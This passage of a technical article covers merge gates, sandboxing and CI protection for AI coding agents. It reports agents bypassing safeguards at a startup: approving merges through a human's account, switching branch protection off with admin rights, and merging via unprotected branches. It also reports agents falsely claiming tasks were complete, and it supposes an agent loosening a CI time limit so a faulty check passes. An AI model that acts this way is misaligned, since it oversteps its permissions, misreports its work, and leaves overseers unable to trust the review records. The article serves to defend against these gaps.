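Size limits did better than their place in the table suggests, because a strategy that few people have tried can't get many votes. The number of votes for size limits was 61% of the number of people who used them, compared with 37% for requiring a change to be ready. Meetings and messages did badly both in total votes and relative to their number of users. But these votes are opinions about what makes reviewing easier, and a reviewer could find a strategy very helpful without catching any more faults.

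The most popular way to make checks harder to skip is to move them from the reviewer to the author, who has the same incentive to skip them. This works best when software can confirm that the author did them.

### Required gates and the ways around them

When a check must pass before code can be merged, the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether it is worth 40 minutes, and colleagues can't press for an exception with a quick message. GitHub calls this branch protection because it applies to chosen branches (separate lines of work within a repository).

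Manji based the two merge gate conditions described earlier on experience at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers and many coding agents. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted GitHub's records to show that a second person had approved every change. Excluding routine merges by an update bot, all 263 merges into the main branch from 3 to 16 October 2026 had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's.

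The records were accurate, but 71 of those merges (27%) rested only on an approval that one of Manji's agents had submitted through his account. The gate accepted these approvals because it checked for a second account, and GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. Sometimes Manji had made the decision himself and the agent passed it on, and other times he had left the decision to the agent. He didn't record which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a second person considered.

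The company also found ways around the gate itself:

- In late September and on 1 October, agents switched the protection off for individual merges and then back on. They could do so because Manji's account had administrator rights.
- A script for merging changes recorded failed checks as passing.
- On 14 October, an agent merged a whole series of dependent pull requests in under a minute through branches that had no protection.

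Manji mentions another gap that caused no trouble at Bashi AI. GitHub's branch protection accepts a required check marked "skipped", so code can be merged even if the check never ran. A team that runs a slow test only under certain conditions should block the merge if the test was needed but skipped.

Letting the agent rerun failed checks also weakens the gate. Suppose the simulated payment service answers late in a random half of runs, so each run has a 50% chance of exposing Fault C. If the gate accepts the latest result and the agent may rerun a failed check twice, the faulty version has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of passing. The gate should keep the result of every attempt and permanently reject a version of the importer if it pays an invoice twice in any of them.

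When a required check is slow or often wrong, engineers ask for exceptions. If it takes 40 minutes and rejects one correct change in ten, they will soon ask an administrator to let urgent changes through. This is another reason to leave long fuzzing runs until after the merge. The team still has to make those runs a condition of the release, or they may be skipped when a deadline is close.

### Safe settings by default

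When a check runs by default, the reviewer doesn't have to do anything to run it, and skipping it takes extra work. Defaults suit sandboxes particularly well, but Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on, so a busy developer who does nothing runs Claude Code without it.

The alternative is to have people approve an agent's risky actions one by one, but the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests this works poorly. Requiring approval or a warning was the most common safeguard, used by 63% of respondents. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. For 36%, this included access to the internet or outside services, and for 21%, reading passwords or other sensitive files.

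People who reviewed the agent's code carefully weren't much more careful when approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. Most of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey can't show what caused the difference, but it suggests that warning developers about the risks is a poor substitute for running agents in a sandbox.

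Teams also have reason to choose these settings together. In the survey, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much freedom an agent had, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security accounted for 2%. If everyone sets up their own machine, the importer's protection will depend on who is working on it.

### Matching the depth to the risk

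A team can't give every change the full set of checks, so it should decide in advance which changes get them, as in the earlier comparison of a web page's text, an internal report and the payment importer. The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, and ten hours is enough for 15 checks of 40 minutes each.

Suppose 60 changes arrive in a week. Fifteen of them handle payments or personal data, and each of these has a 6% chance of containing a fault that the check would catch. For the other 45, the chance is two in 300, or about 0.67%. The average is still 2%:

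(15 × 0.06 + 45 × 2/300) ÷ 60 = (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 60 = 2%

If reviewers pick 15 changes at random, they will catch 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 faults a week on average. If they pick the 15 risky ones, they will catch 0.9 in the same ten hours. In practice, the advantage depends on how well the team can tell which changes are risky.

People don't reliably review agents' actions closely on their own. Wu and colleagues asked respondents about seven types of action. For six of them, respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved agents' actions without close review more often than other respondents did.

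Reviewers of deployment files aren't consistent either. These files control how a program is built, tested and put into service, so a mistake in one can affect every later change. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) compares agents' pull requests that changed both the program and its deployment files with similar ones that changed only the program. It uses two datasets of merged pull requests created in June and July 2025.

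| Share merged with no comment or review from another person | Program only | Program and deployment files |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agents, larger dataset (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, smaller dataset (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, smaller dataset (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In the larger dataset, agents' changes to deployment files got slightly more attention than their other changes. In the smaller one they seemed to get less, although 80 pairs are too few to be sure. In both, about half of the deployment changes were merged without comment from anyone else, typically within about half an hour. Some of these may have been read by someone who merged them without commenting, so the figures may overstate how often nobody looked.

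When Soualhi and Suleiman looked only at pull requests from outsiders who couldn't change the project themselves, they found that other people had reviewed 82.7% of the human-written ones and 63.6% of the agent-written ones. The gap therefore can't be due only to project insiders who used agents and saw no need to consult anyone.

The earlier rule, in which CI sorts changes by the files they touch, avoids this inconsistency.

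### Proof that a check ran

An agent's message that all tests pass is poor evidence, as the Copilot case shows. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents report a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken. A ticked box on a form is hardly better, because a reviewer can tick it in a second without doing the 40-minute check.

The evidence should come from the system that ran the check. It should name the exact version tested and say how much testing took place, since one second of fuzzing also ends without a failure. For the importer, a useful record might look like this:

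```
version       8f3c1a
tests         412 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped
fuzzing       30 minutes, 1,000,000 inputs, longest file 100,000 characters
simulation    1,000 seeds, half of all answers late, 0 double payments
attempts      1
started by    CI, using settings approved on 2 November
```

A reviewer can read this in well under 2.4 minutes. The longest file matters because of Fault B. The reviewer can tell from the number of attempts whether someone kept trying until the check passed.

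Manji also wrote a program that checks GitHub's records to see whether each merge met both of his conditions. It doesn't rely on GitHub's enforcement, so it can find merges made while the protection was off. Of the 332 merges between 28 September and 16 October (again excluding the bot's), 24 failed at least one condition. Four had never received any approval. The program needs about a thousand read-only requests to examine 786 pull requests, so a company could run it every night.

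Such a program can check that an approval exists, but not who made the decision. The simplest remedy is to give agents their own accounts, so that their approvals can be identified as theirs, and to keep them from using people's logins. If an agent only passes on a person's decision, the record should include that decision separately, although this still wouldn't prove that the person had read the code.

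A team can also test the gate by submitting a change with a known fault, such as the importer that adds refunds to the total. If the change gets through, something in the gate is broken. This test would probably have exposed the Bashi AI script that recorded failures as passes. It takes little effort because a machine can repeat it every week. The team needs to make sure the deliberate fault can't reach production.

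### Keeping agents away from the gate's settings

CI follows instructions in ordinary files, often in the same repository as the program, so an agent that can edit the program can often edit the checks on it too. Of the ag  pull requests that Soualhi and Suleiman studied, about 4.5% changed both the program and its deployment files, and more than 70% of those touched the files that control CI or automatic deployment.

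Most of these edits are probably legitimate, since a new feature may need a new test job. But a small edit can also defeat a gate. Suppose CI allows the importer one second to read a file of 100,000 characters, and the agent's version still contains Fault B. The agent could fix the code that rereads every line, or it could raise the limit in the settings from 1 second to 1,200. The importer needs 999 seconds, so the check would then pass, and CI would accurately record a successful run. The agent could do this without bad intent, because raising the time limit is a normal way to deal with a slow test.

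Soualhi and Suleiman recommend strict access controls based on file paths. In practice, the repository can require a named owner to approve any change to the CI files, the test limits or the list of permitted network addresses. Until the owner approves a change, CI should keep using the last approved version, as with the test files. The owner has to be a person, or at least an account that the author's agent can't use. Otherwise the rule would fail as the approvals at Bashi AI did.

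The events at Bashi AI also show that protecting the files isn't enough. Branch protection is a GitHub setting that someone can turn off without changing a pull request. An agent's login should let it propose changes and read results, but not control protection rules, required checks or other accounts. If protection must be turned off in an emergency, a person should do it from a separate administrator account, and the system should alert the rest of the team.

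These controls cause some delay. When somebody reviewed or commented on agents' pull requests that touched both kinds of file, the median time to merge was about 50 hours in the larger dataset and about 16 hours in the smaller one. Those that nobody commented on took about half an hour. Review explains only part of the difference, since people are more likely to comment on a difficult change. The rule would apply to 9 or 10% of agents' pull requests in these datasets, including those that changed only deployment files. The team could reduce that share by covering only the files that define the checks.
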